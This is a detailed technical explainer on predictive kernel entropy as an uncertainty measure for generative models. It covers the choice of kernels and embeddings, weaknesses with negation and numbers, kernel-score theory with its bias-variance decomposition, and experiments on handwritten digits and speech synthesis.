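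Anyone who sets γ from the data should pool distances over many inputs. Setting γ separately for each question, as 1 divided by the mean squared distance between that question's answers, would give all three questions in the table a similarity of exp(−1) = 0.37. This would cancel the differences in spread that the score is supposed to measure.

### Images, speech and text

Gruber and Buettner used no embedding map in their main image experiments. They flattened each 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit into a list of pixel values and applied the RBF kernel. They set γ to 1/728, giving 728 as the number of pixels. The correct number is 784, but an 8% change in γ hardly matters.

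Comparing images pixel by pixel makes the distance between them very sensitive to position. Suppose a digit contains a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with white pixels equal to 1 and black ones equal to 0. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, so the squared distance is 40. Erasing it changes only 20. By this measure, a digit with a slightly shifted stroke is less like the original than a digit with the stroke missing. This is probably less of a problem for small images of centred digits than for photographs.

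For speech, Gruber and Buettner compared raw waveforms, which are lists of air-pressure values. They padded the shorter recordings with zeros to make the lengths equal, and the resulting vectors often had more than 100,000 dimensions. They used the Laplacian kernel and set γ to 1 divided by the length of the longest waveform for the sentence. This makes the similarity exp(−a), where a is the average absolute difference per time step, so a long sentence doesn't get a low similarity just because it has more time steps.

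They expected the RBF kernel to behave more erratically in so many dimensions. When they repeated the evaluation with it, the trends were similar but less steady, and the correlation with the error was slightly weaker. This may be partly because the RBF kernel squares the differences between waveforms. If two waveforms differ by 0.1 at every step, the Laplacian similarity is 0.90 and the RBF similarity is 0.99, so the RBF scores have less room to vary. Squaring also gives more weight to a few loud moments.

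Neither kernel measures how similar two recordings sound to a listener. Delaying a 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds reverses the sign of every value in the waveform, although the tone sounds the same. The kernels can therefore assign very low similarity to two good readings of a sentence with slightly different timing, and zero-padding lowers the similarity further if one reading is longer. An embedding map trained on speech might be insensitive to such differences.

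For text, they embedded each answer with e5-small-v2, a small sentence encoder, and applied the RBF kernel. They don't state γ for these experiments. In a later paper from the same group, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025), Walha, Gruber and colleagues kept the RBF kernel but switched to all-mpnet-base-v2, a larger encoder, and scaled its vectors to length 1.

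### Swapping the embedding or the kernel

To find out how much these choices matter for text, Gruber and Buettner reran their question-answering tests with five embedding maps.

| Embedding map | Dimensions | Trained on TriviaQA's training set |
|---|---|---|
| e5-small-v2 | 384 | No |
| gte-large | 1,024 | No |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 768 | Yes |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | Yes |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 384 | Yes |

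On CoQA, all five gave about the same AUROC. On TriviaQA, the two MiniLM models did somewhat better than the other three, which were similar. Gruber and Buettner suggest that the MiniLM models benefited from having seen TriviaQA's training set, and that training an embedding map for a specific task could improve the score further. Their explanation for the MiniLM results is plausible but incomplete, because all-mpnet-base-v2 had seen the same data and did not do noticeably better.

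Gruber and Buettner also compared kernels on the e5-small-v2 embeddings. The RBF, polynomial and cosine kernels gave nearly equal results, while the Laplacian kernel was often worse. They found the near-equality surprising because e5-small-v2 was trained with cosine similarity. It is less surprising if the vectors have length 1, since the three kernels then rank pairs of vectors in the same order.

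Repeating the image evaluation with the Laplacian and polynomial kernels gave the same findings, with minor differences. The reported exception was that, with the polynomial kernel, a measure of how much separately trained models disagree had a strong negative correlation with the error. This correlation did not appear with the RBF or Laplacian kernel. The polynomial kernel also depends on how much of an image is white. Its scaling constant for these images was 784, so a model that always generates the same image of a digit has an entropy of −0.002 if the digit has 100 white pixels and −0.017 if it has 200. The RBF and Laplacian kernels give −1 in both cases.

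Gruber and Buettner conclude that the embedding map matters substantially more than the kernel and deserves more care in choosing. Their comparison supports this only weakly, since changing the embedding made little difference on CoQA. All five embedding maps are also general-purpose sentence encoders, so they may well share the same weaknesses.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It keeps the final formulas of semantic entropy and three related scores and changes only how answers are compared, using an encoder trained to recognise whether two answers state the same fact. This improved the result in 120 of 126 settings. The best combination had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Predictive kernel entropy was not among the scores tested, so the size of its gain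 could be different.

### A kernel without an embedding

Some languages and types of sequence have no good embedding map. For these, Gruber and Buettner tested the contiguous-subsequence kernel, which compares runs of consecutive tokens. Let kₜ(x, y) be the number of ways to choose a run of t consecutive tokens in x and an identical run in y. A run that occurs twice in x and three times in y therefore adds six. The kernel is

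k(x, y) = kₜ(x, y)/√(kₜ(x, x) kₜ(y, y)).

Dividing by the square root keeps the value between 0 and 1, and gives a text a similarity of 1 with itself.

For example, if t = 2 and each word is a token, ignoring capital letters, "The capital is Paris" contains the runs *the capital*, *capital is* and *is Paris*. "Paris is the capital" contains *Paris is*, *is the* and *the capital*. The two texts share one run, *the capital*, and each text shares three runs with itself, so the similarity is 1/√(3 × 3) = 0.33.

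"The capital is Rome" shares two runs with "The capital is Paris", so their similarity is 0.67. This contradiction has a higher similarity than the rewording. With t = 1, which ignores word order, the rewording would have a similarity of 1 and the contradiction 0.75. But t = 1 would also treat "Paris beat Lyon" and "Lyon beat Paris" as identical. Gruber and Buettner had no separate data for tuning t, so they took t = 2 from earlier work.

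One-token answers need a special rule because they contain no run of two tokens, which makes the formula 0 divided by 0. In the experiments, this kernel did worse than embedding-based kernels but usually better than lexical similarity, a simpler score based on overlapping words.

### Contradictory answers with similar embeddings

Sentence embeddings measure similarity of content, but two answers can be very similar without being equivalent. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* lists this as a limitation of grouping answers by their embeddings. For example, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" have the same topic and differ in only one word, so an encoder trained to find related texts gives them similar embeddings.

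Hoche and colleagues measured the problem by taking correct answers and changing only the key fact. Over 1,000 such pairs, a general-purpose sentence encoder gave a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. AUROC depends on how the uncertainty scores are ranked, so it can still be high when contradictory answers are this similar. If rewordings of the same fact had a similarity of 0.98, a model that contradicts itself would still get a higher uncertainty score than one that only rephrases. The ranking fails when rewordings are less similar to each other than contradictory answers are.

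An encoder can rate a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a near-equivalent. In an example from Cao, human raters scored the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. The encoder bge-base-en-v1.5 gives this pair a cosine similarity of 0.88, but gives the first sentence and its negation 0.96. Suppose one model alternates evenly between the first sentence and the near-equivalent, while another alternates evenly between the first sentence and its negation. With the cosine kernel, the predictive kernel entropy is −0.94 for the first model and −0.98 for the second, so the model that contradicts itself looks more certain. No choice of γ in the RBF kernel can fix this, because the kernel preserves the order of the cosine similarities.

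The example is unfavourable but not rare. For pairs that people rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 52% of cases, averaged over ten embedding models. For pairs rated above 0.8, this still happened in 23% of cases.

Longer answers probably make this worse, since one word is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only by the words "very well". Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gives a similarity of 0.98.

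*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) traces much of the effect to shared words. In this study's sentences, a reversal typically keeps most of the original words, while a faithful restatement replaces nearly all of them. For example, an instruction still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original after "withhold the study drug" was changed to "administer the study drug". But when Frias compared reversals with restatements that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoder set-ups out of nine separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. Good encoders represent the meaning, but differences in wording can hide it. These figures are rough because each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind.

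This is fairly encouraging for short factual answers, because repeated samples from one model often use the same sentence pattern, so most of the variation comes from the fact itself. A user can reduce the variation in wording further by asking for only the name or the year. Long, free-form answers are riskier because their wording varies much more.

### Numbers

Numbers are another difficulty for embeddings. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with a correct and an incorrect answer that differed only in the number. They checked which answer's embedding was closer to the question's. Across 13 embedding models and several number formats, the correct answer was closer only 54% of the time, and the MiniLM and MPNet encoders were close to chance.

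The test is harder than kernel entropy requires, because an encoder has to identify 20% as over 15%, whereas kernel entropy only needs 20% and 5% to be far enough apart. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* provides more direct evidence by comparing its embedding-based score with semantic entropy. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems with numerical answers, the embedding-based score had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy for all six language models, by 0.01 to 0.04. On Natural Questions, it had a higher AUROC for five of the six. Each gap on SVAMP is within or close to the margin of error, but the consistent direction suggests that numbers are a real weakness for the embedding-based score.

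One possible fix is to extract the number from each answer and multiply the text similarity by 1 if the numbers match and by 0 if they don't. The product of two kernels is also a kernel, so the theory still applies. For quantities where a close answer is acceptable, an RBF kernel on the numbers can replace the exact match.

### Embedding the question with the answer

A short answer may be ambiguous without its question. "London" could mean a city, a surname or the author of *The Call of the Wild*. Raveendran and colleagues therefore join the question to each answer before embedding the combined text, and *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* does the same.

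The shared text also makes the vectors more alike. Suppose an encoder averaged its token vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Two different one-token answers would have a cosine similarity of 0 on their own, but 0.95 when joined to the same 19-token question. Real encoders adjust each token's vector to its context, so the similarity should not follow this arithmetic exactly, but a kernel for joined texts will probably need to be narrower. This may be one reason σ = 0.1 worked best in the comparison of widths.

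The encoder from Hoche and colleagues also takes both the question and the answer as input, but it is trained to focus on the fact in dispute. They sampled several answers to each question from a Llama model, and a second language model marked each one correct or incorrect. Each training example contains two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question. Training pushes the similarity between the two correct answers at least 0.2 above the similarity between a correct answer and the incorrect one. This similarity is an inner product of unit vectors, so predictive kernel entropy could use it directly as a kernel.

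These examples never pair two incorrect answers, because the marks do not show whether two wrong answers agree. A model that lacks a fact may well give several different wrong answers, and the encoder isn't directly trained to tell those apart. The encoder still improved the existing scores in most settings, so this gap can't be too damaging on the questions tested.

Other ways of comparing answers have drawbacks too. A language model's internal vectors can serve as embeddings, but Hoche and colleagues found that these vectors gave contradictory sentences with the same ending a mean similarity of 0.87. In a test on questions about pictures, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) found that a separate sentence encoder captured the consistency of the answers better than the model's internal vectors. Entailment models, which judge whether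 one text follows from another, tend to score similar answers too low. Hoche and colleagues report that these models gave pairs of correct answers with very different lengths a mean similarity of only 0.29.

Fine-tuning can improve how well an encoder handles negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned an existing encoder on synthetic examples of negation and hedging. This significantly improved its performance on negation benchmarks, while its general performance stayed comparable.

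Before relying on an embedding map, it makes sense to check whether it puts rewordings closer together than contradictions on answers like those the model will give. The test answers should come from a different source than the ones used for tuning. Frias tried to correct cosine similarity for the number of shared words. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful rewrites, the corrected version was 75% accurate on one collection of sentences but only 53% accurate on another from a separate writing session.

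## Why spread can predict error, and when it points the wrong way

Predictive kernel entropy compares a model's outputs with one another, not with the right answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has the same entropy as a model that is always right. Whether spread predicts error therefore depends on how the model's outputs relate to the truth. Gruber and Buettner study this connection through a loss function called the kernel score, which contains the kernel entropy.

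### The kernel score

Suppose a model has output distribution P for some input, and the correct or observed outcome is y. The kernel score is

S(P, y) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. Lower scores are better. The second term rewards outputs that resemble y. The first is the expected similarity of two outputs, or −H(P), so it penalises the model for concentrating its outputs.

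In the earlier example, a model gave the answers A, A, A, B and C, and the average exact-match similarity over pairs was 0.30. If A is correct, three of the five answers match it, and the estimated score is 0.30 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.90. If B is correct, the score is −0.10. If the correct answer is D, which the model never gave, the score is 0.30. With this kernel, the score ranges from −1 for a model that is always right to +1 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

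*Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (Steinwart and Ziegel, 2017) defines a kernel score half this size, but the factor doesn't change which forecast scores better.

### Why the score penalises concentration

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and a forecaster who knows this announces a probability p. With the exact-match kernel, the expected score is

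p² + (1 − p)² − 2(0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)).

The honest forecast, p = 0.7, has an expected score of −0.58. Lower is better, so it beats forecasting rain with certainty, which scores −0.40, and forecasting 0.5, which scores −0.50. Without the first two terms, which penalise concentration, the honest forecast would score −1.16 and the certain one −1.40, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

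A score is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Brier's score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. Multiplying out the squares gives

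Σ pᵢ² − 2p_y + 1,

where p_y is the probability of the actual outcome. This is the exact-match kernel score plus 1.

Kernel entropy H(Q) is the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true distribution Q and announces it. That score is E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)], where all the draws come from Q. The two expectations are equal, so the score simplifies to −E[k(Y, Y′)], which is H(Q). In the rain example, it is −(0.7² + 0.3²) = −0.58.

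Waghmare and Ziegel explain that every proper score has an entropy in this sense and also a divergence, which is the amount by which the expected loss exceeds that minimum. The table gives three examples from Gruber's thesis.

| Score | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, −log p_y | Shannon entropy | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
| Brier score, less 1 | −Σ pᵢ² | Squared distance between the lists of probabilities |
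| Kernel score | Kernel entropy | Squared maximum mean discrepancy |

Gruber argues that choosing an uncertainty measure therefore means choosing a loss. On this view, people should use Shannon entropy if they care about the log score and kernel entropy if they care about similarity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that predict numbers, and recovers familiar measures such as the predictive variance. But properness doesn't determine which loss is best. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

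### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions. Its square is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ come from P, and Y and Y′ come from Q. Since the middle term is −H(Q), the expected kernel score is

E[S(P, Y)] = H(Q) + MMD²(P, Q).

MMD² is ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖², the squared distance between the average vectors of P and Q. It can't be negative, so no forecast has a lower expected score than Q itself, which means the kernel score is proper. Steinwart and Ziegel give the same argument.

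The score is strictly proper if different distributions always have different average vectors. Kernels with this property are called *characteristic*. Gruber lists the RBF and Laplacian kernels as characteristic, and cosine similarity and the polynomial kernel as non-characteristic. Suppose one model's embeddings point north or south with equal probability, and another's point east or west with equal probability. With the cosine kernel, both average vectors are zero, so the MMD is zero even though the models have no outputs in common.

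Even with a characteristic kernel, very different distributions can have a small MMD. In the earlier comparison, correct answers and answers with one fact changed had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. If a model always gives the same altered answer, and its similarity to the correct one is 0.91, the squared MMD from the truth is 2 − 2 × 0.91 = 0.18, although every answer is wrong. With the exact-match kernel, it would be 2.

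The kernel score can be computed from one observed outcome, whereas estimating MMD requires several draws from Q. This is useful because a question-answering dataset may have only one reference answer per question. But a perfect model's expected kernel score is H(Q), which varies from input to input, while its MMD is always zero. Gruber and Buettner therefore warn against comparing kernel scores between different kinds of image, because a worse score may mean only that the real images are more varied.

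### Noise, bias and variance

Retraining a model on new data, or from different random starting weights, gives a somewhat different output distribution P. Let μ̄ be the average of μ_P over all possible training runs. The difference between one model and the truth then has two parts:

μ_P − μ_Q = (μ_P − μ̄) + (μ̄ − μ_Q).

The squared length of the whole difference is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts, plus twice their inner product. The inner product averages to zero over training runs, because μ_P − μ̄ averages to zero and μ̄ − μ_Q is fixed. Adding H(Q) gives Gruber and Buettner's decomposition:

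expected score = H(Q) + ‖μ̄ − μ_Q‖² + E‖μ_P − μ̄‖².

H(Q) is the *noise*, the expected score of a perfect forecaster, which training cannot improve. The squared distance from μ̄ to μ_Q is the *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over training runs. The last term is the *distributional variance*, which measures how much individual models differ from their average. The derivation assumes that the outcome is independent of the training run, as it is for a fresh test example.

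For example, suppose 20% of people write the digit 7 with a crossbar. Training a model to draw sevens is equally likely to produce a version that draws the crossbar 30% of the time or one that draws it 50% of the time, so the average probability of a crossbar is 40%. If the kernel only checks whether two sevens both have a crossbar or both lack one, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
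|---|---|---|
| Noise | −(0.2² + 0.8²) | −0.68 |
| Bias | 2 × (0.4 − 0.2)² | 0.08 |
| Variance | 2 × 0.1² | 0.02 |
| Expected score | Sum | −0.58 |

The factor of 2 appears because an error in the probability of a crossbar causes an equal error in the probability of no crossbar. Calculating the scores directly gives −0.66 for the first version and −0.50 for the second, which also average −0.58. Adding 1 to the noise gives the Brier score decomposition, 0.32 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.42.

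A year earlier, *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) derived a decomposition for proper scores in general. That decomposition requires the predicted distribution itself, whereas the kernel version needs only samples. The kernel version also covers models whose errors are related, for which the earlier one has no term.

Two formulas in the sources contain misprints. The published proof of the kernel decomposition begins with a stray minus sign before the score, and Gruber's thesis omits the square on the first term of the kernel score.

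### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines several models. Here, it produces an output by picking one of its M members at random and sampling from it, so its average vector is the average of the members' vectors. If the members come from the same kind of training, the ensemble has the same noise and bias as a single model, and only the variance changes.

The ensemble's deviation from μ̄ is the average of M individual deviations. Its squared length is therefore the sum of M² inner products, divided by M². In M of these, a deviation is paired with itself, and the expected value is the distributional variance V. The other M(M − 1) pair two different members, and their expected value is the *distributional covariance* C. The ensemble's variance is therefore

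V/M + C(M − 1)/M,

and its expected score is lower than a single model's by (1 − 1/M)(V − C).

If the members are independent, C is 0 and the variance falls to V/M. In the example of the sevens, two independently trained models would reduce the variance from 0.02 to 0.01. If all members deviate from the average in the same way, C equals V and averaging does not reduce the variance. Ueda and Nakano derived this kind of decomposition for squared error in 1996, and Gruber and Buettner recover it as a special case.

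Gruber and Buettner apply the formula to an ensemble that takes only one training run to produce. Its members are copies of an image model saved after successive epochs, or passes through the training data. Leaving out the first 20 epochs, they estimate V as 0.0052 and C as 0.0049. The gain from M copies is therefore (1 − 1/M) × 0.0003, which can't exceed 0.0003 however large M is. Ten copies would gain 0.00027, while ten independent models with the same V would gain 0.0047, about 17 times as much. The ratio is rough because V and C are rounded, so their difference could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0004.

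### Where predictive kernel entropy comes in

Estimating the distributional variance requires several models. Gruber and Buettner's estimator takes the average similarity between outputs from the same model, excluding each output's pairing with itself, and subtracts the average similarity between outputs from different models. Suppose six models always answer 1431 and four always answer 1432. With the exact-match kernel, the similarity within models is 1. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different models, 42 agree, so the similarity between models is 0.47 and the estimated variance is 0.53. Each model has an entropy of −1, the lowest possible, so the disagreement does not show up in any single model's entropy.

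Gruber and Buettner recommend using at least ten models, and sampling at least as many outputs from each as there are models. More outputs per model make the estimate less noisy, but the estimate converges to the true variance only as the number of models grows. Training such ensembles is impractical for many generative models.

Their argument for using a single model starts from another way to write the variance. Let P̄ be the average output distribution over all training runs. Then

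V = E‖μ_P‖² − ‖μ̄‖² = H(P̄) − E[H(P)].

H(P) is the predictive kernel entropy, and estimating it requires only one model. Gruber and Buettner note that this entropy appears both here and in the kernel score, and suggest that it may therefore substantially influence the error.

This is a reason to test predictive kernel entropy, but it doesn't prove that it works. Predictive kernel entropy is not one of the three error terms. The noise term is the entropy of the true distribution Q, not of the model's distribution P. H(P) appears in the variance formula with a minus sign, so if H(P̄) stays the same, more spread within each model means less variance, which is the opposite of what an uncertainty score needs.

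### When entropy and error move in opposite directions

Gruber and Buettner don't derive a condition for the sign of the relationship, but rearranging their definition is enough to find one. Let s = E[k(X, Y)] be the expected similarity between an output and the target. Then

expected score = −H(P) − 2s.

If the outputs' similarity to the target, s, stayed the same, higher entropy would always mean a better score. Higher entropy can accompany a worse score only if more spread-out outputs are also less similar to the target by a large enough margin.

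The table gives the expected score for three inputs with different entropies, under three assumptions about s.

| H(P) | s equals −H(P) | s is 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 | s is always 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

When s equals −H(P), outputs are as similar to the target as they are to one another. This holds if the model is perfect (P = Q). The expected score is then H(P), and its correlation with entropy is 1. When s is constant, the correlation is −1, and the inputs with the most consistent outputs have the worst scores.

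The correlation changes sign halfway between these cases. If a straight line fitted to s against H(P) has slope b, the line fitted to the score against H(P) has slope −1 − 2b, so the correlation is positive only if b is below −0.5. Similarity to the target must therefore fall by more than 0.05 on average for each 0.1 increase in entropy.

If an RBF kernel is too narrow, s is nearly constant because it is close to 0 for every input. It can also be nearly constant when an irrelevant difference between the outputs and the target, such as the timing of a speech recording, outweighs everything else. Among inputs where the model misses the target equally badly, the kernel score is worst where the outputs are most concentrated. Gruber and Buettner found a positive correlation between spread and error for images and a negative one for speech.

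A strong correlation between the entropy and the kernel score, whether positive or negative, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the kernel score contains the entropy. If s is constant, the correlation is −1 even though the entropy carries no information about how close the outputs are to the target. If P = Q, the correlation is 1 even though the model has no errors. High entropy then identifies inputs whose outcomes naturally vary, not inputs where the model is wrong.

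The extreme case is a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question with one correct answer. With the exact-match kernel, H(P) = −1 and s = 0, so the score is +1. The true distribution also has entropy −1, so MMD² is 1 − (−1) = 2. The model has the lowest possible entropy and the highest possible error, and more sampling doesn't help. A model that chooses evenly among a hundred wrong answers has an entropy of −0.01 and a score of 0.01. Both models are always wrong, but the consistent one has a much worse kernel score.

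For questions marked right or wrong, the condition on s is easier to meet. With the exact-match kernel and one correct answer, s is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Entropy is then useful if s tends to fall as entropy rises, even if s falls too slowly for entropy to correlate positively with the kernel score. Suppose a model answers one question correctly half the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The entropy is −0.50 and the expected score is −0.50. On another question, the model is correct 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, so the entropy is −0.22 and the expected score is −0.58. Entropy is higher on the second question, where a sampled answer is more likely to be wrong, even though the kernel score is better (lower) there.

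### What theory can guarantee

Gruber's thesis says that there is still no theoretical explanation for kernel entropy's performance, and that guarantees would require one. Gruber suspects that the nearly linear relationship between entropy and kernel score in the image and speech experiments is no coincidence. The rearranged formula partly explains this relationship, which is linear whenever s changes linearly with entropy or hardly changes. The formula doesn't explain why s should behave that way for a particular model.

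The relationship is positive even for an imperfect model if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that among all inputs for which it predicts a distribution P, the outcomes also follow P. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 to each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct for 70 of them. Each question has a fixed correct answer, so P differs from Q on every question. The kernel score is −0.82 for each of the 70 questions and −0.02 for each of the other 30, so the average is −0.58, which is exactly H(P). For a calibrated model, the average score over inputs with the same prediction always equals the entropy of that prediction.

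In the first version of the example, where the more likely answer is right on all 100 questions, the average is −0.82 instead, because the model is less confident than it should be.

Gruber also proves that, for a calibrated model, the pooled outcomes of all inputs with the same predicted entropy have at least that much entropy. Gruber sees this as support for a cautious threshold, because inputs above the threshold are uncertain as a group. However, we can infer little from the result about individual questions. If a model is rightly certain of Paris for one question and Rome for another, each prediction has an entropy of −1, but the pooled answers have an entropy of −0.5. Both results depend on calibration. Gruber notes that modern neural networks are often overconfident, and leaves extending calibration methods to generative models for future work.

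With the exact-match kernel, −H(P) equals Σ pᵢ², which is at least p² if the correct answer has probability p. So p can't exceed √(−H(P)), whether or not the model is calibrated. The table shows what this implies for a question with one correct answer.

| H(P) | Highest chance that a sampled answer is correct | Best possible score | Worst possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.64 | 0.8 | −0.96 | 0.64 |
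| −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| −0.04 | 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.04 |

High entropy therefore guarantees that sampled answers are often wrong. At an entropy of −0.04, at least four in five are wrong. The guarantee applies to the true entropy, not to a noisy estimate from ten samples, and it requires a kernel that scores different wordings of the correct answer as identical. The model's most common answer may still be correct, because the guarantee is about randomly sampled answers.

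Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the model is correct. At an entropy of −1, the model may be always right or always wrong, and the formula can't be used to tell which is more likely. That depends on how often the model is consistently wrong on the questions people ask, which can only be measured by tests with known answers. Gruber and Buettner advise users to check any adaptation of their method on unseen test data and to watch for changes in the kind of input the model receives.

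## Images and speech: what the experiments found

Theory does not determine whether high entropy accompanies large or small errors. In Gruber and Buettner's experiments, high entropy was associated with worse kernel scores for images of handwritten digits but better scores for speech.

### Handwritten digits

The images came from InfiMNIST, a program that generates unlimited new digits by slightly distorting images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This is useful because bias and variance are averages over training sets, and most researchers have only one. Gruber and Buettner drew 20 training sets of 60,000 images each and trained a diffusion model on each set for 40 epochs. The models were conditional, meaning that the user names a digit and the model draws it.

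They then generated 20 images of each digit from every model and compared the images pixel by pixel with an RBF kernel. They computed the predictive kernel entropy from only one model, as someone would in practice. The distributional variance, which measures how much models disagree, required all 20 models. The table shows how the two quantities correlated with two measures of error across the ten digits.

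| | Kernel score | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive kernel entropy | Strong, about 0.95 | Weak |
| Distributional variance | Weak | Strong, about 0.95 |

The correlation between entropy and kernel score probably arises mainly because people write some digits in more ways than others, so it is less encouraging than it looks. The expected kernel score is the entropy of the real images plus the squared MMD, and only the MMD measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one. Suppose three digits have the following values.

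| Digit | Entropy of real images | Squared MMD | Expected kernel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.90 | 0.012 | −0.888 |
| B | −0.80 | 0.004 | −0.796 |
| C | −0.70 | 0.008 | −0.692 |

In an example with invented numbers, the model draws digit A worst, yet A has the best (lowest) kernel score because real examples of A look alike. If the model's entropy for each digit is close to that of the real images, the entropy's correlation is almost 1 with the kernel score and −0.5 with the squared MMD. The real trained models also had small errors, with low bias and a measured variance of only about 0.005.

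Gruber and Buettner conclude that entropy and variance can both predict the correctness of generated instances, each for a different measure of error. The experiment supports a narrower claim for entropy, because the model's only input is the name of a digit. Entropy therefore has a single value for all the sevens and can't be used to tell which of 20 sevens is malformed.

Ten digits are also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a larger set of inputs, a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99. The correlation held throughout training, which makes a fluke less likely, although successive versions of the same models are not independent tests.

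The strong correlation between variance and squared MMD is also partly expected, because the squared MMD, averaged over training runs, is the bias plus the variance. Once the bias is small, the squared MMD and the variance are nearly equal. The bias reached its minimum after about 5 epochs and settled after 10, while the variance took about 20.

The correlation did not get worse when the experiment used one training set instead of 20 and trained a deep ensemble on it, which is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Someone with a single dataset could therefore estimate the variance, but would still have to train several models.

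### A digit the models rarely saw

In *mode collapse*, a generative model stops producing some of the variety in its training data. This often affects groups with few training examples. To provoke it, Gruber and Buettner cut the number of images of zeros to about 1%. This seems to mean 1% of the usual number, because when they repeated the test with other digits, the rare digit had about 60 images and each of the others had about 6,000.

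After 5 epochs the models collapsed on zeros. The bias rose while the variance kept falling. Gruber and Buettner describe this as the opposite of overfitting, in which the variance rises and the bias falls. Other kernels gave the same result. But when they made 2 or 3 the rare digit instead, the models did not collapse, although the bias was higher than with the normal number of images. So rarity alone isn't enough to cause collapse, and the experiment doesn't show what makes zeros different.

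The variance does not reveal the collapse because the models all fail in the same way. Suppose every model draws a 6 when asked for a 0, and the kernel only checks which digit an image shows. All the images show the same digit, so the variance is 0, but the bias is 2, its highest possible value. Calculating the bias requires real images of zeros for comparison, so a user who has only the model can't do it.

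Gruber and Buettner plotted the MMD, bias and variance for the rare digit, but not its predictive kernel entropy. The entropy could rise or fall, because a model that always drew a 6 would have the lowest possible entropy, while one that drew all nine wrong digits equally often would have high entropy.

Larger models have a milder version of this problem. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that current text-to-image models often generate homogeneous outputs. In one test, the researchers prompt models for an image of an apple and check whether the colour varies. A model that draws only red apples has low entropy for this prompt because its outputs lack variety, but the low entropy is little indication of whether the apples are well drawn.

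Researchers who want variety use the same quantity to measure success. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) computes the average cosine similarity between vectors from the image encoder DINOv2 for pairs of images generated from the same prompt, and counts a lower average as better. With its sign changed, this average is predictive kernel entropy with a cosine kernel. High predictive kernel entropy may therefore be what the user wants when the prompt is open-ended.

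Gruber and Buettner ran one more image test, which examined variance rather than entropy. They trained 12 copies of DCGAN, an image generator from 2015, on 64-by-64-pixel celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. At the stages of training where the variance was high, an ensemble of all 12 had a lower squared MMD than the individual models, as the decomposition predicts.

### Speech

For the speech experiment, Gruber and Buettner trained Glow-TTS, a text-to-speech model from 2020, on 90% of LJSpeech, a dataset of 13,100 recordings of one woman reading aloud, with transcripts. They trained copies of the model from different random starting weights (10 according to the main text, 12 according to the appendix), but needed more than one copy only to estimate the variance.

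Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers generated 10 waveforms for each of 100 test sentences and compared them with a Laplacian kernel. They couldn't calculate the MMD because each sentence has only one real recording, so the experiment can't separate the model's error from natural variation in how people read a sentence.

The entropy was very low at first and rose until about 10,000 training steps, when the kernel score also levelled off. From then on, entropy and kernel score had a strong negative correlation, and the sentences with the most consistent outputs had the worst scores. For the digits, the entropy had shown no trend during training.

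Gruber and Buettner explain that training has to widen the predicted distribution to succeed, and that badly fitted sentences have a narrower one. They attribute the low entropy early on to the model generating only very short clips at first. Their account plausibly explains why entropy rises during training. As an explanation of the differences between sentences after training, it mostly restates the correlation, since a narrow distribution is by definition one with low entropy.

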